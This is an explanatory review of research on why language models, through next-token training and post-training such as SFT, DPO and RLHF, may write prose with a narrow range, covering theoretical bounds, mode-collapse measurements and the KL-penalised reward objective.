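A collision is an event defined on a pair of responses. The probability of any event can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits to the square root of half the divergence. A pair of independent responses has twice the divergence of one response, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the divergence for one response. The same proof works if collisions are replaced by any measure of similarity between 0 and 1.

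| Model's probabilities for mat, sofa, roof, piano | Collision probability | Collision ratio | Gap | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 (same as the text) | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 each | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 3/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/16 | 0.59 | 1.70 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The bound matters for the strong claim that any next-token generator must write ordinary prose, because if training brings a model close enough to its target, the model's range must also be close to the target's.

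### Synthetic languages, surveys and code

Skobelev and colleagues first tested the theory on two artificial languages, whose true probabilities they knew. In both, each token depends on the previous 16. For each language they trained 100 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) at each of 100 sample sizes. For one language, the models started from random settings. Their output was too varied when they had the least data, and too narrow over most of the range of sample sizes. For the other language, the models had first learned to favour a few common tokens, and with only 500 training sequences their collision probability was about 4.5 times the language's own.

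The paper concludes that fine-tuning has no built-in direction. This is algebraically correct, since the last term can outweigh the other two. But those two terms always act in the same direction, and for most sample sizes the models ended up too narrow. The experiments therefore lend some support to the idea that next-token training on limited data narrows a model, though not to the idea that the narrowing is permanent, because it shrank as the data grew.

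The next experiment used real people's answers to three opinion surveys. The researchers gave four models a survey question and a description of a demographic group, then compared the models' probabilities for the listed answers with those of people in the group. These are the median collision ratios before any fine-tuning:

| Model | General Social Survey (US) | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
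|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

With more than about 3,000 examples of human answers, all twelve medians were within 10 per cent of 1. Qwen3.5-2B began with almost exactly the human range on the General Social Survey, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

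The experiment shows that ordinary next-token training on human answers can remove the narrowness the four models started with. That initial narrowness isn't evidence about next-token training, because all four models had already gone through post-training.

The last experiment used human solutions to programming problems. Two programs are almost never identical, so the researchers compared their structure by counting the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones, with ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios towards 1.

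### How far the bound reaches

The bound is less useful for stories than for survey answers, because a survey answer is one choice from a short list and a story is a thousand choices or more. The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, so an error of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound then allows a gap of up to 7.1 between two probabilities, which can't differ by more than 1 anyway. It is informative only when the total is below one nat, which at 0.05 nats per token means fewer than 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. A story of 1,000 tokens would need an error below 0.001 nats per token. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't informative for their own code experiment, where programs can run to hundreds of tokens.

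None of their experiments used literary prose. Their results make it implausible that next-token training must narrow a model, but they don't show how much it narrows fiction in practice.

Training error and collision probability are also insensitive to rare styles. Suppose one text in 10,000 has some unusual style, and a model writes in that style only once in 100,000 texts, a tenth as often as it should. This adds only about 0.00014 nats of error per text and hardly changes the collision probability, so a model could lose many such styles and still have an excellent score. Training error is lowest when the model matches the true frequency of every style, but there is very little training pressure to correct these last small errors, which matter most for distinctive prose.

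### Errors that build up over a long text

A model is trained to predict each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it predicts from text that it partly wrote itself. An early mistake therefore puts it in a context unlike those it learned from, where further mistakes are more likely. Measurements of base models show that their output gets steadily less repetitive as this happens, so the effect doesn't support the argument that next-token prediction narrows prose.

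*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* found that GPT-2's perplexity on human text was 23.7, equivalent to choosing among about 24 equally likely words. Over long generations, its own entropy corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2, or about 61 words. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, this difference can grow with the square root of the text's length, even if the model's error per token is small.

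Cao and colleagues, who found the same drift in much larger base models, call a model calibrated when its entropy equals its error on human text. Human entropy is hard to measure directly, but it can't exceed this error, which equals human entropy plus a divergence that is never negative. A model whose entropy is higher than its error must therefore be more varied, token by token, than the people who wrote the text. This was true of the base models on Wikipedia passages and Reddit stories. Sui's comparison with professional fiction suggests the opposite, and nobody has yet settled why.

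This extra variety is no gift to writers, because much of it is incoherence. Cao and colleagues explain it with a deliberately simple model of learning. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the word of rank *i* has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*<sup>α</sup>. After *m* training tokens, there are always some that the model has seen only once. If it happens to produce one of these, it no longer knows how to continue and goes off the rails. The chance of this at each step is proportional to

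$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For the Reddit stories, α was about 1.1, which gives an exponent of −0.10. At that rate, reducing the drift tenfold would take 10<sup>10</sup> times as much data. For computer code, which has fewer rare tokens, α was 1.5 and the exponent −0.33. In newer model families, drift fell at similar rates as the models grew, with exponents of about −0.13 for the two kinds of prose and −0.35 for code, so larger models do little to fix the drift in stories.

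Developers reduce excess entropy by lowering the temperature, cutting off the least probable tokens, or post-training the model. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced entropy and raised the error on human text, which means that the models covered less of what people write. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy, though this pattern with size did not hold in every model family.

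Next-token prediction leaves the model prone to losing coherence after a rare word, and the usual remedies suppress rare words even when they would have caused no problem. This is the most convincing explanation of how next-token prediction contributes to narrow prose.

The trade-off isn't a law, however. Cao and colleagues describe a correction that looks at where each candidate token would lead:

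$$p'(\text{token})\;\propto\;\exp\big[(1+a)\ln p(\text{token})-a\,H(\text{rest of the text after that token})\big]$$

With a positive *a*, a token loses probability if the text after it would be very uncertain. A surprising word that sets up a coherent continuation therefore keeps more of its probability than an equally surprising word that leads to confusion, whereas temperature treats the two alike. They prove that this adjustment can calibrate a model without raising its error on human text, if another model can learn to predict the future entropy accurately. Nobody could run the procedure as described, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

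### Choosing the punchline first

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* that next-token training is badly suited to learning text whose writer worked out a later part first. For example, whoever made up the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." presumably thought of "sneakers" before the question, but a reader gets the question first. They make the strongest case for a structural limit, because they identify a particular thing that is hard to learn and test it under controlled conditions.

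Their simplest task, sibling discovery, has the same structure as the joke. There are five "parents", each with 500 "children", and a valid string consists of two children of the same parent followed by the parent. In the joke, "shoes" and "spies" are the children and "sneakers" is the parent. The model is trained on a sample of valid strings and has to produce new ones without being shown the family tree.

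The efficient way to do this is to choose a parent, pick two of its children, and write the parent last. A model that works like this only has to learn 2,500 facts about which children belong to which parent. But next-token training doesn't encourage this approach. When the model learns to predict the parent, both children are already in the context, so it can look up the parent they share instead of learning to choose a parent first and use it to pick the children.

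The second child is the difficult one to predict, because the model has only the first child to predict it from. Without the concept of a parent, the model has to learn pair by pair which children go together. There are about 1.25 million ordered pairs, and the 50,000 training examples cover at most 4 per cent of them. In general, for *m* parents with *n* children each, learning pair by pair raises the number of facts to learn from around *mn* to around *mn*².

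The researchers scored each model by the fraction of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. They compared next-token training with two alternatives. In multi-token training, the model also predicts the whole string at once, with dummy tokens in place of the earlier correct tokens, so it can't look up the parent from the children. The second alternative, a diffusion model, starts with all tokens masked and fills them in over many steps, in any order.

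Adding multi-token training to Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, raised its score nearly fivefold on sibling discovery and on a related task, finding triangles in a hidden network. Diffusion models with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. Multi-token training did little for models that small, perhaps because it is a harder objective to learn.

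In a small GPT-2 model, the main fault of next-token training was copying. It produced more varied valid strings than multi-token training did at the same stage, but more of them came straight from the training data.

One follow-up test also suggests that the missing plan explains only part of multi-token training's advantage. When the researchers put the parent first in the string, which removes the need to plan, next-token training improved but still did far worse than multi-token training did on the original, harder order.

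Nagarajan and colleagues call their finding a "data-inefficiency result", in contrast to earlier work on a task where next-token learning fails completely. A next-token generator can represent the sibling task perfectly by picking any child, then any sibling of that child, then their parent. The researchers expect the gap to close with enough data, but in the range they tried, next-token training stayed short of the best possible score while multi-token training nearly reached it.

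It is unclear how much data would be enough for prose. Jokes and plots with prepared endings are common on the web, but each one is about different things, and there are far more than 1.25 million connections a new one might use. The argument is therefore plausible for fiction, but the only test on ordinary text gave weak evidence for it. In news summarisation, multi-token training made the summaries of larger GPT-2 models slightly more varied at the same quality on one dataset. The effect was absent in smaller models and inconsistent on another dataset.

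Models that reason at length before they answer may also avoid some of the difficulty. A model can write "sneakers" in its notes and then compose the question, so the parent comes first. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test this, and they doubt that writing out candidates one by one is an efficient way to search a very large space. That is a fair concern about finding the best punchline, but a writer often needs only a good one.

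### Putting the randomness at the start

The same paper questions where the randomness in generation should come from. Ordinary sampling makes a small random choice at every token. To keep many stories possible, a model has to work out at each step how probable every next word is across all of them. It might be easier to pick one story at random at the start and then write it.

To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues put unrelated random letters, usually ten capitals, in front of every training example, a method they call seed-conditioning. At test time they gave the model new random letters, and it produced varied, original strings even with greedy decoding, where the letters were the only source of randomness.

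Without seeds, the Gemma models scored close to zero even when they sampled at a positive temperature, because their original outputs had collapsed to a single string. Fine-tuning had left them far narrower than the distribution that minimizes cross-entropy. Seeds helped under both next-token and multi-token training, so next-token prediction alone can't explain the collapse.

Nobody knows why the method works, given that the letters are meaningless. On two of the tasks, it beat ordinary sampling in the small GPT-2 model only under a default setting that limits sampling to the 50 most probable tokens. It made no difference to the variety of news summaries. The model also has to be trained with seeds from the start, so a user can't get the effect by typing random letters into a chatbot.

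### Avoiding errors and covering everything

Theorists have also studied whether any system that learns from examples can avoid mistakes and still use the whole of a language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan modeled this as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). A "language" is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a new string, and it wins if from some point on all its strings belong to the language. They proved that an algorithm can always win, for any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But their algorithm wins by generating strings from smaller and smaller parts of the language.

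An example with numbers shows why an algorithm might retreat to generating only part of a language. Suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown starting point upwards, and the lowest number the algorithm has seen is −7. If it outputs −8, it may be wrong, because the language might start at −7. If it never goes below what it has seen and the language includes all the integers, it will miss most of the negative ones. More examples don't help, since the lowest number so far is always a possible starting point.

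Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) generalized this in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. For most interesting lists of languages, no algorithm that writes token by token can both stop making mistakes and eventually become able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. The proof allows any finite computation at each token, so it covers every current language model. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), found the same conflict under every formal definition of breadth researchers had considered by then.

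Algorithms can do much better when they don't have to meet the strict requirement of complete coverage. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the strings in a fixed order and asked what share of them the algorithm eventually produces. An algorithm can avoid mistakes and still guarantee a positive share. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), the first guarantee was one-eighth. Later work raised it to one-half, the highest possible, because the opponent can reveal the other half of the strings before the algorithm produces them.

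That average can hide gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some lists of languages, an algorithm that stops making mistakes must produce almost nothing from arbitrarily large regions of the language. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of the language an algorithm produces can fall to zero if each string has to appear by a deadline. The paper also shows that the algorithm can again produce half of the language on time if it may keep making mistakes, at a rate that shrinks towards zero, and if the deadlines grow a little faster than in proportion to a string's place in the order.

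These theorems apply much better to facts than to fiction. They assume that every string is either valid or invalid, but in a story an invented event isn't an error, and a broken sentence may be deliberate. They also concern which strings a system can write, not how often it writes them. A model sampled at a temperature of 1 gives every string some probability, so it has complete breadth in this sense, and as a result it occasionally writes nonsense. The problem with the negative numbers comes from learning only from correct examples. A person who learned that way would face it too, so it is hardly specific to next-token prediction.

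Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears if the learner sees examples of invalid strings alongside valid ones. In the number game, the learner would eventually either be told that −8 is wrong or see it among the correct examples. They suggest that post-training feedback could supply this information, reducing mistakes while limiting mode collapse. On this theory, post-training should be able to widen the range of what a model can safely write.

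## Mode collapse: how much range post-training removes

Researchers usually find that a post-trained model's responses to the same prompt are more alike than its base model's. They call this mode collapse, meaning that a model's responses concentrate on a few types when many would be acceptable. A mode is a peak in a distribution, and the term comes from work on image generators, some of which produce only a few kinds of picture.

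To apply the definition, researchers must decide when two responses belong to the same type, which responses are acceptable, and whose range the model should match. Most studies take the base model as the standard. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses the training data instead. In one of its examples, a model writes only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception.

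Mode collapse is a loss of variety between responses, so a model can repeat itself within a text without having collapsed. If a model writes one sentence forty times in its first story and a different sentence forty times in its second, each story is repetitive, but the two stories differ. Model collapse is a separate problem that occurs when developers train several generations of models on text by earlier models, and rare kinds of text gradually disappear.

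Some narrowing is intended, as when a model stops giving wrong answers. Wu and colleagues note that narrowing sometimes helps, for instance when models produce efficient code more often. But fine-tuning can narrow a model too much even when the goal is correct answers. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found that as SFT on reasoning problems made first attempts more accurate, it lowered the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. The model's attempts at each question had converged on one line of reasoning and one final answer.

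### From forum posts to controlled studies

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post, is an early account of the problem in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Even at a temperature of 1, the model answered "are bugs real?" in almost the same way every time, saying that there is no one answer and individuals must decide for themselves. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. At a temperature of 1.9, the text became incoherent before it had moved far from the usual answer.

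The writer originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF and added a correction at the top. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The reply also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the post-trained models. However, the base model more often got stuck repeating a few sentences within a text.

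A commenter objected that the entropy of single tokens can miss mode collapse. In the commenter's example, every story a model writes ends in a wedding party, but the wording along the way may be as unpredictable as ever. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole responses, and several later studies did so.

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF in 7-billion-parameter models. According to Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, RLHF made the models' summaries less varied in both wording and meaning. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured each stage of post-training separately in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of single tokens and the variety of whole responses differently.

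These studies didn't settle which stage of post-training is responsible for the loss of diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that earlier researchers had attributed the loss to SFT in reasoning, DPO in narratives and the reward stage in creative tasks, without testing how much it depended on the training data.

### Thirteen versions of one model

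Karouzos and colleagues separated the training stages by using Olmo 3, a model family whose developer publishes the training data and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after every stage. They compared 13 checkpoints derived from the same base model, each with 7 billion parameters.

- **Think** (three checkpoints, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning examples that only two other models wrote.
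- **Instruct** (three checkpoints, after the same stages) answers directly. Its SFT data comes from more sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) skips SFT and DPO and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks included mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6 and compared the final answers, excluding the reasoning.

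They measured range across the 16 responses by lexical variety, semantic distance and logical difference. Lexical variety is the number of distinct runs of one to five tokens, corrected for length. Semantic distance is 1 minus the average embedding similarity of all pairs of responses, so it is 0 if all the embeddings are the same. Logical difference comes from a classifier that predicts whether sentences in one response imply or contradict those in another. It is near 0 if the responses imply one another, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications.

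The Vendi score estimates how many different types the responses amount to. The researchers put the embedding similarities of all *K* responses in a *K*-by-*K* table, divide it by *K*, and find its eigenvalues λ. These add up to 1, so they have an entropy, just as probabilities do:

$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

A set of 16 identical responses scores 1, a set of eight copies each of two unrelated stories scores 2, and a set of 16 completely unrelated responses scores 16. The score uses the same embeddings as semantic distance, so agreement between the two measures isn't independent confirmation.

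Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. This table shows how much semantic distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
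| RL-Zero, all tasks | – | – | −7 | 93 |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| RL-Zero, stories | – | – | 0 | 100 |

Think and Instruct went through the same three methods but lost their range at different stages, so the method alone can't explain the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early drop to its having only two teachers. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources helps preserve a model's range. But the two Olmo datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

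The Instruct figures reflect two rounds of SFT, because the Instruct model's SFT began from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The first round cut the average range to 38 per cent of the base model's, and the second, on broader data, raised it to 62 per cent. So SFT can also restore range. For stories, though, the second round recovered only about an eighth of what the first had removed.

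RL-Zero, the apparent exception, probably kept its range in stories because its training hardly affected them. None of its rewards concerned creative writing, and a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Its results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning can improve a model's fiction without narrowing it.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrows the answers. They made the Think models skip it by inserting an empty reasoning section. Range stayed about the same on most tasks, while accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points, and they concluded that the narrowing lies in the trained model itself. Their claim that range never recovered is too strong, because the semantic distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32, and rose for both kinds of news summary too. But the summaries got worse,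 so much of the extra range may have been bad summaries. For stories, semantic distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, far below the base model's 0.54.

Some of the overall loss of diversity comes from removing wrong answers, and how much depends on the task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the semantic distance was 0.41 among all the base model's programs but only 0.12 among its correct ones. The final Instruct model scored 0.09 on both, so most of the apparent loss came from removing faulty programs. By contrast, on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, the distance among responses that met the requirements fell from 0.33 to 0.16, almost as much as among all responses.

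### What happened to the stories

Stories have no answer key, so the researchers judged their quality by having a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, compare each checkpoint's stories with the base model's. The prompts came from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit.

| Checkpoint | Vendi score | Semantic distance | Lexical variety | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | 0.54 | 0.23 | – |
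| Think, after SFT | 2.9 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 2.6 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 2.8 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 97.3% |

The fall in Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6 shows that the stories became much more similar as measured by the embedding model, but not what they have in common. A score of 2.6 doesn't mean that the language model has two or three plots, because 16 different stories would score about 2.7 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8.

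Karouzos and colleagues interpret the rise in lexical variety as a sign that post-trained models express the same content in varied words. That may be true of answers to factual questions, but the claim is too strong for stories, whose logical difference stayed above 1 throughout. Lexical variety is measured across all 16 responses together, so a base model that gets stuck in loops scores low even if it repeats something different in each one. Post-training may therefore have reduced repetition within each story while making the stories more like one another.

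The judge's preference is compatible with this loss of range. The judge compared two stories at a time, so its preference couldn't reflect how much a model's 16 stories resembled each other. Someone who asks for a single story wouldn't notice the resemblance either, but an editor who receives hundreds would.

Winning 97 per cent of comparisons with a base model of this size is also fairly easy, because base models often fail to write the story at all. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, saw base models treat story prompts as short pieces of text to continue. Such failures may make the base model's range look wider than the range of its actual stories, because a stray comment about the prompt is far in meaning from any story.

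The temperature probably worked in the other direction. The researchers used 0.6 throughout to keep the comparison fair, but Olmo's developer recommends 1 for the base model, whose stories had a Vendi score of 7.9 at the recommended settings. The prompt format may matter too. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that the chat template, the fixed markers that developers put around a user's message, itself reduces the variety of responses. All 13 checkpoints belong to one family of small models, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

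### Counting only good responses

Shypula and colleagues argue that range is worthless without quality. They measured both in base and post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 32 responses to each of 100 story prompts. GPT-4.1-mini scored the quality *V* of each story and the similarity of pairs, both from 0 to 1. The quality-adjusted distance between stories *a* and *b* is

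$$d(a,b)=V(a)\,V(b)\,\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(a,b)\big)$$

The table gives effect sizes, which are the difference in score between two groups of models divided by the standard deviation. Positive numbers mean the second group scored higher.

| Comparison | Quality | Range, unadjusted | Range, quality-adjusted | Lexical variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base and SFT | 2.19 | −2.61 | 1.66 | 2.53 |
| Base and preference-tuned | 2.18 | −4.58 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
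| SFT and preference-tuned | 2.36 | −2.39 | 1.54 | 1.48 |

Before the adjustment, these results agree with the Olmo study that stories were better, more varied in wording and more alike in content after post-training. The adjusted range rises because the formula multiplies by quality twice. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and differ by 0.9 on average, while a tuned model's have a quality of 0.8 and differ by 0.4. The adjusted distance is 0.08 for the base model and 0.26 for the tuned one, so the tuned model has about three times the adjusted range although its stories are much more alike.

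This measure makes sense for someone who wants a supply of usable stories. If a base model writes 4 good stories in 32 attempts, each of a different type, and a tuned model writes 30 good ones of 8 types, the tuned model produces twice as many types, but its good stories are more alike than the base model's.

Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues as evidence that preference-tuned models are more varied among high-quality outputs. Shypula and colleagues tested this directly only for code, by discarding every program that failed to run. Among the remaining programs, preference-tuned models generally had more duplicates than SFT models. They scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran. Nobody made the same comparison for the stories, so we don't know how much more alike the good ones became.

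One disagreement is harder to explain by the choice of measure. In the Llama families, preference tuning made stories clearly more alike than they were after SFT, while DPO removed only 6 to 9 per cent of the range of Olmo's stories. The Llama result is an effect size, which depends on how much the models in each group differ, so it isn't directly comparable with Olmo's percentages. But Olmo's SFT may also have removed so much range that there was little left for DPO to remove.

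### Allowing for length

Post-training also changes how much a model writes, and length affects most measures of range. Cheng and colleagues start from the branching factor, which Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) introduced in *LLM Probability Concentration*. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Cheng and colleagues add up the entropy over the whole response instead, including the uncertainty about where it will stop:

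$$\text{total entropy}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H(\text{token } t\mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})\Big]$$

*N* is the length of the response, which varies between samples. They sampled three pairs of base and post-trained models at a temperature of 1, drawing 100 responses to each of 100 story prompts. The lengths in the last column follow from their figures for total entropy and entropy per token.

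| Model | Branching factor | Total entropy (nats) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 → 2.1 | 445 → 454 | 350 → 550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 → 3.1 | 1,320 → 471 | 660 → 440 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.7 → 2.2 | 692 → 892 | 330 → 1,120 |

The branching factor fell in all three models, by 48 to 75 per cent. Total entropy stayed about the same in Qwen, fell by 64 per cent in Llama and rose by 29 per cent in Gemma. These changes differ mostly because of story length. Gemma had far fewer options at each step after post-training, but its total entropy rose because its stories were more than three times as long.

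But total entropy also counts rewordings of the same plot, and the number of possible rewordings grows with length. If a model always writes the same 1,000-token story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every fifth token, its total entropy is 200 bits. If the story were twice as long, the total would be 400 bits, even though the model would still produce only one plot.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared entropy with semantic distance across stories, mathematics, code and sentence completion. At average entropy per token, and allowing for length, post-trained models' responses were more alike in meaning than base models'. But semantic distance rose about three times as steeply with entropy in the post-trained models. They conclude that these models turn uncertainty about tokens into differences in meaning more efficiently. Longer stories from base models also tended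 to have less entropy per token, a tendency that was weaker in the post-trained Llama and Gemma and reversed in Qwen. The variety that remains after post-training may therefore be more useful, though there is still less of it at each token.

Length could also have affected the Olmo result. An embedding has a fixed size however long the text is, which Cheng and colleagues warn can hide differences between long texts. Karouzos and colleagues checked whether tasks with longer responses had less range, and found no systematic pattern. But they compared different tasks, so their check can't rule out an effect of length when a post-trained model writes longer stories than its base model for the same prompt.

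Embeddings can also make stories look more different than they are. A story about a lighthouse keeper and one about a baker may be far apart in embedding space even if both begin with the weather and end in a quiet reconciliation. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that models' stories had a narrow range of openings and emotional arcs, even when the models' post-training was designed to preserve diversity.

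## Why post-training narrows what a model writes

Researchers have blamed the loss of range on the people who judge responses, the objective that training maximises, how training proceeds and the example data. Several of these explanations start from the same formula for the model that preference tuning would produce if it worked perfectly.

### The model that training aims for

In RLHF, the developer wants the tuned model to earn high rewards while staying close to a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. Let r(y) be the reward for a response y, and let π<sub>ref</sub>(y) and π(y) be the probabilities that the reference model and the tuned model give it. The training program tries to maximise

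$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The number β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify moving a given distance from the reference.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why the KL penalty is used. Without it, the model with the highest average reward always gives the single best-scoring response, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Earlier researchers who maximised reward alone had seen text lose fluency and variety in translation, summarisation and story generation.

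With the penalty, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

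The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other model can do better.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They think this interpretation explains how the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. Later researchers have used the same formula to explain why diversity disappears.

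They start from the odds between two responses, where Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

A reward gap of 0.5 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. Suppose the reference model gives "mat" a probability of 50 per cent, as before, and the reward for "mat" is 0.5 higher than for the other three words. Its probability rises to 99.3 per cent. If "piano" had the higher reward instead, its probability would rise from 12.5 to 95.5 per cent. The formula predicts a narrow model in both cases, but the model favours the ordinary sentence only in the first.

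The same thing happens with many options. If a thousand plots start out equally likely and their rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, tuning at β = 0.1 would reduce the model's entropy to that of somewhat over a hundred equally likely plots, even though most of the thousand scored nearly the same.

### How a slight majority becomes a near-certainty

Developers usually train reward models on the assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward gap between two responses equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other. If 62 per cent of judges prefer response A, the gap is about 0.5. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combine this with the formula for the best model. If a share p of judges prefers A, then

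$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the judges' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to counting each comparison as 10 to 100 independent ones. The table shows how often the best model would choose A if the reference model were equally likely to choose either option.

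| Judges who prefer A | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 62% | 0.50 | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only at β = 1 does the model match the judges. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the mismatch, which is a little unfair, since the penalty is the only part of the objective that favours range at all. Their more precise complaint is that it does two jobs with one setting. It can be split into

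$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

where the entropy rewards range and the other term rewards text that the reference model finds likely. A developer who raises β to get more range therefore also holds the model closer to its reference.

Slocum and colleagues also say that when judges have almost no preference between two synonyms, the tuned model will pick one of them nearly every time. By their own formula, this depends on β, the weight on the KL penalty. A 51 per cent preference is enough when β is 0.01 but not when it is 0.1. If judges are exactly split, the reference model's odds stay the same.

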